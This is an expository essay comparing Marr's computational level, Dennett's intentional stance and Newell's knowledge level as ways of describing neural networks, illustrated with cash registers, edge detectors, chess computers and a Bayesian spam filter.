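# Marr's computational level and Dennett's intentional stance as descriptions of neural networks

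## What are Marr's computational level and Dennett's intentional stance?

The computational level and the intentional stance are two ways of describing a complicated system without describing its parts. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, introduced the computational level. A description at this level specifies the function a system computes (the rule that takes each input to an output) and explains why that function suits the system's task. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act sensibly given those beliefs and desires.

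Marr was writing about brains, and Dennett about people, animals and chess computers. Both ideas have since been applied to artificial neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to read. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to the systems behind chatbots. Dennett's stance is also used in debates about AI safety. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies it to the question of how far it makes sense to treat a given AI system as an agent.

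### Marr's cash register

Marr set out his scheme in the book *Vision* (1982). He thought neuroscientists could not understand vision by studying only neurons, just as they could not understand flight by studying only feathers. Someone who knows aerodynamics can see why feathers and wings are shaped as they are. Marr wanted a similar theory for information processing, and he introduced it with the example of a supermarket cash register.

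The register adds numbers. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so 3 and 4 go to 7. Its properties hold however we write the numbers or calculate the sum. The order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the result, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has a negative that cancels it.

But why should a register add, and not multiply? To answer, Marr looks away from the machine and at shopping. He lists four rules that people feel to be right when they pay for things:

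1. Buying nothing is free, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item alone.
2. The cashier can ring up the goods in any order and reach the same total.
3. A customer who sorts the goods into two piles and pays for each pile spends the same as one who pays for everything at once.
4. A customer who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing.

These rules of fair exchange match the four properties of addition. Multiplication breaks the first rule, because buying a five-dollar item and nothing else would cost zero dollars.

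Marr says it is a theorem that the rules define addition, which makes addition the right thing for the register to compute. Strictly, the four rules also allow other functions. A register that cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four, but it would charge about $4.50 for a $3 item and a $4 item together. One more rule would leave only addition, for instance that a one-cent item always raises the bill by one cent. Marr's argument would still work the same way, using facts about the task to rule out candidate functions until, ideally, only one remains.

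A computational-level account has two parts. The "what" is the function a system computes, and the "why" is an argument that this function solves the system's task in its environment. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators have discussed only the "what", and they give an example that shows what the "why" adds. A group of cells in the brainstem receives signals that encode how fast the eye is moving and sends out signals that encode where the eye should be. The "what" is integration, the operation in calculus that adds up a changing rate over time. The "why" is a fact about eyes that nobody could find out by looking only at the cells: the distance an eye has travelled is the integral of its velocity. A circuit that integrates will therefore send the eye to the right place, whereas one that factorised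 numbers would not.

Marr never gave a precise general definition of the computational level. His remarks on it are "often brief and somewhat vague", according to *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, and philosophers have interpreted them very differently. Some think the level only states the phenomenon that the lower levels explain. Others think it describes idealised competence, or specifies only the mathematical function. Bechtel and Shagrir insist that it must include the environment. Marr's cash-register passage favours their view, because he defines the level there as what the device does and why, and argues for each part separately.

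The algorithmic level is below the computational level and covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. A cash register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a column exceeds nine. Roman numerals would require a different and clumsier procedure for the same sums. The implementation level is the lowest and covers the physical material that carries out the steps. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that never loses, which two researchers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

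The three levels constrain one another only loosely, and some facts need explaining at one level and not another. The afterimage left by staring at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. A bistable circuit in the brain may help explain why the Necker cube, a line drawing, seems to flip between two orientations, but few people would be satisfied by an explanation that left out the drawing's two equally good three-dimensional interpretations. The number of levels is not essential. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) has four, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed.

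### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. He describes three strategies for doing so, which he calls stances.

A player who knows the program can take the design stance, following the program's instructions to predict the machine's reply. The player can do this at different levels of detail, treating the machine as made of strategy-generators, of multipliers and dividers, or of transistors and switches. In each case, the player assumes that every part works as designed. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

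The physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Only this stance can predict breakdowns, such as a computer failing to answer because someone has unplugged it, or what an alarm clock will do when full of liquid helium. In principle, a player could also predict a computer's chess move this way, by tracing the electrical effects of each keystroke through the whole machine, but Dennett calls that a "pointless and herculean labor".

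By 1971, in Dennett's judgement, the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent can still work out what the best move would be and expect the machine to make it. The best move depends on the machine's goals (such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and its information, which may go beyond the position on the board. If the machine has information indicating that its opponent cannot see four moves ahead, its most rational move may be a trap five moves deep.

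This third strategy is the intentional stance. Dennett thinks it is a small step from "information" and "goals" to "beliefs" and "desires", and he doesn't mind if a cautious reader prefers "belief-analogues", since the predictions are the same. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict in this way. Whether the label applies depends on what the predictor is trying to do. An opponent takes the intentional stance towards a computer, while an engineer who wants to improve the same computer takes the design stance and a repairman takes the physical stance.

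In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett went further than he had before. He argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is no further question whether it really believes anything. He put even a thermostat at the low end of the scale of believers, describing it as turning off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough.

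The same essay sets out the strategy in steps. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The working rule is to assume it believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then works out, on the same grounds, what desires it ought to have. For people, these begin with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Finally, the predictor predicts that the thing will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

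The 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting on the left and cheese on the right. The mouse ought to believe that both are there, and being a mouse, it ought to want the cheese and want to avoid the cat. So we can predict that it will go right, without maze experiments or any knowledge of mouse brains. The recipe uses the word "ought" because the predictor derives the beliefs and desires from the mouse's situation and needs, rather than observing them. The prediction can therefore fail if the mouse doesn't have the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

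The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is optimal, so that the machine will find the rational move. A design flaw can therefore make an intentional prediction fail even when every part works perfectly, and someone using only the intentional stance cannot foresee the failure. Predictions can also fail for reasons outside the machine. The goals and information may leave several moves equally good, or the predictor may be too weak a player to find the best one. Every human is now in this second position against a strong chess engine, and can be confident that the engine will win while having little idea how it will do so.

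When a prediction fails, people usually look first for missing information (the person didn't hear, or doesn't know English) or change how much weight they assign to the person's goals. They revise the assumption of rationality downward, piece by piece, only if the failures persist. Dennett imagines a creature that reasons from "A" and "if A then B" to "B" on some subjects but not on others. The predictor can replace the general rule of inference with a separate rule for each subject on which the creature reasons correctly. Each added rule makes prediction more cumbersome. Eventually the predictor is working from a list of the creature's habits and has, in effect, returned to the design stance.

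This room for adjustment raises the suspicion, which Dennett attributes to the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, that explanations based on beliefs and desires can fit any data. Dennett responds with a falsifiable prediction that if you ask a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. This response works for that case because the predictor fixes the belief and the desire beforehand, but it is less convincing when the predictor chooses them after seeing what the system did.

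### Classifiers, language models and reinforcement-learning agents

People wrote the chess programs of 1971 line by line, but neural networks are made differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. An input such as a photograph enters as a set of numbers, each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces the output. In a network that processes images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers may combine these into faces or objects.

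An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve a measure of performance, called the training objective. The objective may be a loss, which training reduces, or a reward, which training increases. It may differ from what the designers wanted from the network, or from what the trained network does on new inputs.

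The discussion below covers three kinds of network. The first is a classifier, which assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, for example a photograph to a species of animal. It typically gives a probability for each category, and the training objective penalises it for giving a low probability to the correct one.

Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. They usually follow this first and longest stage of training with others, in which they train the model on selected examples or reward it for answers that people prefer. To produce text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

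A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated room or a computer system. *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) gives the standard picture, in which the agent has a set of actions that change the environment, a reward function assigns a number to the resulting state, and the agent learns a policy that maximises total reward over time. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each history of observations. If the agent is a neural network, its weights determine the policy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model can also be an agent, with the prompt as its observation and its answer as its action. "Agent" here is a technical term for the part of the set-up that acts and collects reward, so a very simple fixed rule could be an agent even if ascribing beliefs to it would be of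 little use.

Someone predicting what a trained network will do has no human-written instructions for playing chess or writing text to follow. They can run a copy of the network and see what comes out, but Marr objected to the artificial intelligence of his day because running a program was often the only way to learn how it would handle a case. People do know a network's training objective well, because they wrote it, and Ku and colleagues recommend starting a computational-level analysis there. Someone taking the intentional stance would look in much the same place for the network's goals.

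Both approaches leave out the mechanism, but only Dennett's treats the machine as an agent. Marr's account of the cash register refers to numbers, customers and rules of fair exchange, without attributing any desires to the register. Dennett's account of the chess computer needs the machine's goals and information, because we predict its moves by working out what a rational player would do with them. Similarly, we could say that a classifier computes the most probable label for each photograph, or that it believes this photograph shows a dog and wants to label it correctly. These may be the same description in two vocabularies, with Marr's levels and Dennett's stances matching one to one. Or they may be two descriptions, each suited to different networks, that lead to different predictions about an input nobody has tried.

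## Are they two names for the same level?

Teachers of cognitive science often match Dennett's physical stance with Marr's implementation level, the design stance with the algorithmic level, and the intentional stance with the computational level. Teaching notes from HBCSE, a science-education centre in Mumbai, describe Marr as having identified "essentially the same levels" as Dennett, and people discussing AI online often make the same match. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* reports that Dennett himself equated the intentional stance with the computational level, although he thought Marr's name for the level was misleading.

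There are good reasons to treat the two as the same level. Both descriptions start from the world outside the system, Dennett's from the cat and the cheese and Marr's from shopping. Both assume that the system suits its task. In his 1971 paper, Dennett says that by rationality he means only optimal design relative to a goal or a weighted set of goals, under certain constraints. Marr's appropriateness claim has a similar form: the function is the right one to compute, given the task and the environment.

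According to the HBCSE notes, Marr ultimately wanted to find the algorithm and thought this would be easier if people studied the problem first, and Dennett agreed that stopping at the intentional level would leave intelligence unexplained. Kirsh (1983), in an Oxford doctoral thesis that discusses Marr, describes a research programme of this kind. Its followers first interpret a cognitive system as a rational being with knowledge and goals, then infer what sort of control system could have that knowledge and those goals.

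### Newell's knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell worked out the agent description in more technical detail than Dennett had. In *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) set out to explain what programmers mean when they say a program knows something.

Engineers already describe computers at several levels. At the circuit level they talk about currents and voltages, at the logic level about bits, and at the program level, which Newell calls the symbol level, about symbolic expressions. Each level has its own material, components and laws. An engineer can work at one level while knowing little about the others, and can build a system at one level from systems at the level below. Newell proposed another level above the program level.

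At the knowledge level, the system is an agent with a body, some knowledge and some goals. Newell treats the body, for simplicity, as a set of actions. A goal is a piece of knowledge that describes a state of affairs the agent tries to bring about. The agent has no other structure. An observer at this level doesn't know how the agent stores its knowledge or how much it can hold.

One law, the principle of rationality, governs what the agent does. If the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. People rely on this principle all the time. In one of Newell's examples, someone waiting at a restaurant is puzzled when a friend doesn't arrive, because the friend knows where the restaurant is and said she would come.

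The principle often picks out more than one action, so Newell takes "selects" to mean that an action joins a set of candidates. If two actions would both reach a goal, both join the set. If the agent has two goals with candidate sets A₁ and A₂, it prefers actions in the intersection A₁ ∩ A₂. Suppose a commuter wants to arrive by nine and spend less than five dollars. The bus or a taxi would achieve the first goal, and the bus or walking would achieve the second, so the commuter prefers the bus, the only action in both sets.

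Sometimes the intersection is empty, and then the observer has to add preferences between goals. When outcomes are uncertain, the observer may have to add expected values as well. Newell took these extensions from decision theory and game theory, and he denied that any of them leads to a principle that always settles what the agent will do. (A theorist could assign the agent a preference for every possible choice, but Newell thought that amounted to abandoning the project.)

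Newell illustrates the limits of the knowledge level with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?". A princess's lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he would have to marry. The princess knows which is which and nods towards a door, but the story ends without revealing what is behind it. Someone who knew everything the princess knew, and that she wanted both to save her lover and to keep him from her rival, still could not say which door she chose. Newell calls the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because whole ranges of behaviour may be describable only at the symbol level.

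He defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. The observer assumes that the agent has knowledge K and goals G, works out what to do given both, and predicts that the agent will do it. The agent contains a system of symbols and processes that lets it act as if it had K and G, but no single data structure inside it is the knowledge. For example, a good chess player looking at a position could work out whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on without any obvious limit.

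Under this definition, if an agent knows some axioms, the observer ascribes to it everything that follows from them, but no human knows all the consequences of a set of axioms. Newell accepts this and calls the knowledge level an approximation. It is good for predicting that a man can find his own bedroom, but poor for predicting whether he remembers a telephone number he has just looked up.

Newell wrote that Dennett's intentional stance corresponds to the knowledge level, that the two of them were trying to characterise "exactly the same class of systems", and that rationality plays the same central role in both accounts. He also listed some differences. Dennett writes about intentions without mentioning knowledge, gives no technical analysis of intentions, and doesn't show in detail how an intentional description reduces to a description of a program. Finally, Dennett treats a stance as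 something the observer adopts, whereas Newell thinks the levels exist in the machine.

Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, treat the last of these as the distinctive feature of Newell's theory. Newell argues for it by comparison with circuits. Any object can be described by its mass alone, but most arrangements of electronic parts are not logic circuits, and no amount of abstraction will turn them into logic circuits. Having a logic-level description is therefore a fact about the circuit, and Newell thinks the same is true of having a knowledge-level description. Dennett's view is closer to Newell's than it first appears. He lets an observer take the intentional stance towards anything, but the stance gives useful predictions only for some things, and which things those are does not depend on the observer alone.

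In 1971, Dennett took rationality to mean optimal design, but Newell's principle has no notion of a best action. Under Newell's principle, an agent that knows two routes to work may take the longer one, unless saving effort is also among its goals. Newell doesn't mention this further difference, but it matters for the comparison with Marr.

Newell also concedes that the knowledge level assumes "aboutness" without explaining it. Aboutness is the relation that makes a belief a belief about cheese rather than about something else. He expects lower levels to explain it, partly through an account of how symbols come to designate things outside the machine. Dennett's stance also assumes aboutness, since it starts with beliefs that are already about things like cats and cheese.

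Dennett and Newell went on discussing each other's proposals. Dennett commented on Newell in *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?* (1986), and Newell responded in *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988) to a summary Dennett had written of his own book.

Newell's 1980 address does not cite Marr, and later writers have disagreed about where Marr fits. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, pairs the computational level with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's semantic level, where explanations refer to things outside the system, such as numbers or somebody's need for help. That would put Marr, Pylyshyn, Newell and Dennett at roughly the same level. According to *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, however, Pylyshyn and Newell merge Marr's top two levels into one and add a new level of meaning or knowledge above it. If so, the intentional stance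 may well match Newell's top level, but it is one level above anything in Marr.

### Edge detectors and alarm clocks

Marr's theories of vision were mostly about parts of a seeing animal. One theory concerns the retina, which Marr thought performs an early step in finding the edges of objects. He described what the retina computes with the formula ∇²G ∗ I. I is the grid of light intensities reaching the retina, G is a blurring function that smooths out fine detail, and ∇² is a second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing. The star means the filter ∇²G is applied across the whole grid.

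Leaving out the blurring, suppose the brightness along a single row is 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The steps between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the changes between those steps are 2, 4, −4, −2. The sign flips from plus to minus at the steepest jump, between 12 and 18. Marr proposed that the visual system finds edges by looking for these flips, called zero-crossings. The formula is the "what" of his account, and the "why" is that light around us tends to change sharply at physical edges such as the boundaries of objects.

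This account explains what the filter does and why that helps an animal see, without ascribing a desire to the filter. The same kind of account could cover the edge-detecting layers of an image classifier.

Someone could still say that the filter wants to find edges and believes there is one here. Dennett was willing to describe thermostats this way. Newell noticed that programmers do it too, for instance when they say that one part of a program sends knowledge to another. He warned that this treats the part as an intelligent agent and risks the homunculus problem, in which a theorist explains a mind by placing a smaller mind inside it. But he thought such a description could be a good approximation even for a simple part, because the part's goals and surroundings are so limited. The edge detector therefore shows that a computational-level account of a part doesn't need an intentional description,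 but not that such a description is impossible.

An observer also has to ascribe beliefs and desires together. A woman who leaves home with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade, so an observer who changes the belief must change the desire to match. By contrast, anyone can check the formula for the filter against the filter's inputs and outputs without settling anything else about the animal.

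The "why" of a part does depend on the rest of the system, though. McClamrock gives the example of a carburettor, where the same air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. But looking at a valve's surroundings to learn what it is for is very different from ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

The middle row of the pairing, which matches the design stance with the algorithmic level, is also doubtful. In Dennett's example of the design stance, a person reading an alarm clock's face knows what the clock does and what that is good for, but doesn't know any algorithm. Marr puts this sort of knowledge at the computational level. A shopper who trusts a cash register to add up the bill is in the same position, and also assumes the machine works as designed. Since Dennett also applied the design stance to multipliers and transistors, it seems to cover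 material from all three of Marr's levels.

McClamrock argues that Marr's levels are kinds of questions we can ask about any layer of a system, rather than layers themselves. We can ask about the structure at that layer, what its parts contribute to the whole, and how its basic parts are built. A computer may have many layers, with a program running on a simpler program that runs on circuits, and the number of layers in a brain has to be discovered by experiment. Young and West start from Newell's levels and reach a similar view. They treat Marr's levels as ways of inquiring, and suggest that a slightly extended version of Marr's scheme could apply at each of Newell's levels.

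If that is right, we can ask Marr's top-level question about an edge detector or about the whole animal. Dennett designed his stance for the whole animal.

### What did Marr mean by the computational level?

How closely the two levels match depends on how we read Marr. On the reading that *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* calls standard, the computational level states the phenomenon to be explained, in terms of what the inputs and outputs represent. Edge detection, for example, maps representations of light intensity to representations of physical edges. The algorithmic level then explains the phenomenon. Dennett read Marr this way, which helps explain why he thought the two levels were the same. Describing a system by the information it receives and the conclusions it reaches is close to ascribing beliefs to it.

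A bare statement of the phenomenon includes no desires and gives the system no reason to act. If Marr's top level is only such a statement, it also adds very little, since neuroscientists recording from single cells had found that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines long before Marr offered any computational theory of them. The intentional stance is supposed to predict behaviour nobody has seen yet, and a bare statement of the phenomenon can't do that without an added assumption about rationality.

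On a second reading, the computational level describes idealised competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky used "competence" for what a speaker's knowledge of language would allow without the limits of memory, tiredness and distraction. The blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* notes that Marr said Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance had inspired his own. Newell, too, calls knowledge "competence-like", meaning that it is a potential for action whether or not the agent manages to use it. Dennett idealises in the same way when he assumes that the system finds the best move.

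The resemblance is real, and I think it explains much of the pairing's appeal, but plenty of idealised things are not agents. McClamrock points out that we can safely describe a device as an adder if it makes errors only with enormous numbers, but not if it makes errors with any number above seven. In the first case we idealise the device without ascribing beliefs to it. The blog post also argues that even the match with Chomsky is imperfect. A theory of competence includes rules for producing the outputs, whereas on the post's reading Marr's top level gives only the mapping from inputs to outputs.

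On the philosopher Frances Egan's narrower reading of Marr, the computational theory of the retina consists only of the formula ∇²G ∗ I. Theorists later add the claim that the numbers stand for light, as a gloss that connects the mathematics with the everyday fact that animals see edges. The same formula could apply to a grid of temperatures. On this reading, Marr's computational level cannot be the same as Dennett's intentional stance, because the stance attributes beliefs, and a belief has to be about something. Newell's knowledge level differs from Egan's computational level for the same reason.

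Marr's computational level and Dennett's stance also differ if, as Piccinini and Craver propose, Marr's top two levels are sketches of a mechanism, with gaps that researchers later fill with physical parts. Dennett's stance is not a sketch of this kind, because in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), his summary of the book, a system qualifies as a believer "whatever its innards".

Shagrir and Bechtel, who wrote *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, defend a fifth reading. They accept Egan's view of the "what" but insist on the "why", which ties the function to the environment. Their main example is how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. If each eye sees four similar dots, there are sixteen possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system computes a matching that obeys two conditions:

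- Each dot in one image matches at most one dot in the other.
- Disparity, the difference between a dot's positions in the two images, varies smoothly almost everywhere.

Such a matching is correct because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and because matter comes in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. These are facts about the physical world, not about the images. In a world of spiky objects, the same function would not find the right pairs.

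This reading gives the most support to the view that the two levels are the same. A defender of that view can call correct matching the visual system's goal and the smoothness of surfaces its belief. Marr's explanation then looks like Dennett's, in which the system matches the dots in the way that is sensible given that belief and that goal. However, Shagrir and Bechtel point out that the smoothness of surfaces is a fact about the world and not part of the content of the system's representations, so it can't count as the system's belief.

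Suppose someone moves an ordinary visual system to the spiky world. In Marr's terms, it may go on computing the same function, even though that function no longer solves the task. A person taking the intentional stance has to decide what the system now believes. By Dennett's working rule, it ought to believe, after some experience, that surfaces here are spiky. If it keeps matching dots as before, the person must either ascribe a stubborn false belief to it or drop the assumption that it is rational. Marr's account doesn't require this decision because it doesn't ascribe beliefs about the surfaces to the system.

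Shagrir and Bechtel also deny that the "why" has to show the function is optimal. A rule of thumb can pass their test if it succeeds by tracking a real relation in the world. In this respect their reading of Marr is closer to Newell's account than to Dennett's 1971 account, because Newell's principle does not define a best action.

### Whole agents and their parts

Dennett (1981), in *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*, distinguishes two kinds of theory that could develop from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Intentional system theory is abstract and concerns whole agents. Like decision theory, it predicts what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, regardless of how the agent is built. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, observes that it must also include an account of what it is to behave rationally.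 Sub-personal cognitive psychology studies the parts and processes inside a real creature that make it behave roughly as the abstract theory predicts.

Marr's theory of edge detection doesn't fit comfortably in either intentional system theory or sub-personal psychology. It looks sub-personal because it concerns a part of an animal, but it is as abstract as intentional system theory because it states what the part computes without saying how. Newell thought Dennett's sub-personal stance corresponded to the symbol level, since Dennett's usual examples were flow diagrams of AI programs. A flow diagram belongs at Marr's algorithmic level. Dennett's division therefore has no obvious place for abstract theories of parts, which Marr spent much of his time producing.

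The word "level" probably encourages people to confuse the two. Danks (2013) argues in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints* that talk of levels, including Marr's, cannot capture the range of commitments a theory may have. Marr's computational level and Dennett's stance share a commitment to leaving out the mechanism, but they differ over whether the thing described must be a whole agent and whether the description must attribute goals and beliefs to it.

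For some systems, such as Dennett's chess computer, these differences nearly vanish. A computational-level account could say that the machine computes a function from positions to strong moves, and that this function is appropriate because strong moves lead to checkmate. That is very close to the intentional account, because its task is to choose actions that achieve a goal. The two accounts look closest on the standard and competence readings of Marr. Even Shagrir and Bechtel's reading allows the overlap, provided that the account of the task includes the goal and the relevant facts. Egan's reading does not, because she leaves the content out, and neither does the reading of Marr's theory as a sketch of a mechanism. An edge detector has a computational-level description on all of these readings, but that description never needs to include a desire.

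## Does calling a system rational add anything to stating its function?

A spam filter is simple enough to describe completely in both vocabularies. It receives an email and either flags it as spam or lets it pass. A computational-level account needs a function f, which assigns "flag" or "pass" to every possible message, and an argument that f solves a task T in an environment E. The task might be to limit the harm that mistakes cause the mailbox's owner, and the environment is the mail this person actually receives.

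An agent description uses beliefs P and a utility function U instead. P(s | x) is the probability the agent assigns to a state of the world s after seeing message x, and U(a, s) is a number for how good action a is in that state. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of U over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities:

a*(x) = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) U(a, s)

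Here argmax picks out the action that makes the sum largest. The filter faces only two states, since the message is either spam or legitimate. Say that flagging a legitimate message (a false positive) costs c_FP, that passing a spam message (a false negative) costs c_FN, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of spam is p, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP and passing has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as good as passing when

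p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested a filter that counts how often each word occurs in mail people have already sorted, then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the words of a new message into a probability of spam. The filter flags a message if this probability exceeds a threshold, which depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the filter deletes them, losing a legitimate message might be as bad as letting 999 spam messages through, which puts the threshold at 0.999. If the filter instead returns them and asks the sender to write again to a private address, it seems reasonable to treat flagging a legitimate message as 9 times as bad as letting a spam message through, and the threshold falls to 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

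Every agent description yields a function. Given P, U and a rule for breaking ties, the formula assigns one action to each message, so one can write down f and discard the rest of the description. For an agent that acts repeatedly, x is the whole history of observations and f is a policy.

The agent description also suggests why f is appropriate for the task. If P matches how often such messages really are spam, and U matches how bad the mistakes really are, then f keeps the average harm from mistakes as low as possible. If P is wrong, f is still the rational choice given P, but it may be a bad function for the task. Androutsopoulos and colleagues claim that their rule is optimal only to the extent that its probabilities are accurate and words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. They know that the independence assumption is too simple.

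### A utility function that makes anything rational

It is too easy to describe a function as a rational agent. For example, a useless filter might flag every message with an odd number of letters. We can assign utility 1 to whichever action the filter takes on each message and 0 to the other action, because the message is part of the state of the world. The filter's action then always has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, so the filter counts as perfectly rational. The same construction works for any policy.

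A utility function can be constructed to fit everything the filter does, whatever the filter believes. Newell therefore thought that positing such a complete set of preferences "actually abandons the enterprise", because the agent's actions no longer depend on what it knows. The utility function is also useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without first knowing what the filter does with every message.

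Dennett made the same point with a lectern. In a lecture at Oxford, he suggested that the lectern was a fully rational agent that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. He rejected it because everyone already knew what the lectern would do, and he had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit. An intentional description counts only if it lets the observer make predictions they couldn't make before.

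An obvious worry is that this depends on the observer. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without attributing beliefs and desires to it, and a being who could track every particle could predict a person in the same way. Dennett imagines Martians with this ability. A human and a Martian listen as a woman answers the telephone. She learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate the car's whole route first, including its braking at a junction five miles away.

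Dennett argues that a Martian who never took the intentional stance would miss something real. A stockbroker can order the same 500 shares with countless different finger movements, all with the same effect on the market. This is a good answer to the objection that belief depends only on the observer, but it leaves open how much predictive gain is enough to justify attributing beliefs to a system. Other researchers have since tried to settle that with statistical tests for agency.

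Marr's framework has a similar problem, because everything computes some function. The lectern computes a constant function, with the output "stay put" for every input, and so does a boulder on a hillside. But a description at Marr's computational level must also claim that the function is appropriate to the system's task, and this excludes the boulder because nobody has given it one. A lectern's task is to hold a speaker's notes, and it should keep still to do that, so it passes Marr's test even though it fails Dennett's.

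A theorist can also pass Marr's test trivially, by defining the task as "produce exactly the outputs of f". Every function f performs the task defined this way, just as every policy maximises a utility function constructed to fit it. Marr avoided this by basing the cash register's task on shoppers' habits, which he could describe without looking at the register, and Dennett by deriving the mouse's beliefs and desires from its surroundings and needs. Both kinds of description are informative only when the theorist bases the task, or the beliefs and desires, on something other than the outputs they are meant to explain.

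Fixing the task in this way also allows the appropriateness claim to be false. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam and the rest came from a mailing list for linguists. They compared its errors with those of having no filter, counting a blocked legitimate message as 1, 9 or 999 times as bad as a spam message let through. With equal weights, having no filter produced up to 5.66 times as much weighted error as using theirs, and at 9 to 1 it produced up to 3.94 times as much. At 999 to 1, the filter beat having no filter at only one of the vocabulary sizes they tried, 300 words, because a single blocked legitimate message was enough to wipe out the benefit. They concluded that the filter was not safe to use if it deleted what it flagged. The same method of estimating probabilities was good enough for the tasks set by the first two weightings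 but not for the task set by the third.

### What the flags leave open

Suppose an observer can see only which messages a filter flags. The filter flags a message, and the observer suggests that the filter believes the message is spam with probability 0.9 and treats a false positive as nine times as bad as a false negative. A second observer suggests that the filter believes the message is spam with probability 0.5 and treats the two errors as equally bad. In both descriptions the probability just reaches the threshold for flagging, so both predict the flag.

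More messages will not settle the matter. To turn the first description into the second, convert each probability to odds and divide by nine:

| Belief in spam, with costs of 9 to 1 | Odds | Odds divided by nine | Belief in spam, with equal costs | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | pass |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 | pass |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | flag |
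| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 | flag |

The two descriptions agree on every possible message, and the second set of beliefs is also coherent. In Bayes' theorem, the odds that a message is spam are the odds before reading it multiplied by the weight of the evidence in its words, so dividing the odds by nine has the same effect as starting with a lower estimate of how common spam is. In the test collection, 16.6 per cent of the messages were spam. A filter that starts from that figure and weighs the errors 9 to 1 will flag exactly the same messages as one that starts from about 2.2 per cent and weighs them equally.

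Dennett's rule of ascribing the truths that experience has made available favours one of the two, because a filter trained on this collection has had ample opportunity to learn the figure of 16.6 per cent. But applying the rule requires knowing what the filter was trained on, which we can't tell from the flags. In 1971 Dennett thought that ascriptions of belief and desire to unfamiliar living creatures could be based only on the creatures' survival needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection had designed them well. A spam filter has no needs of its own, so we would have to use its builders' purposes instead.

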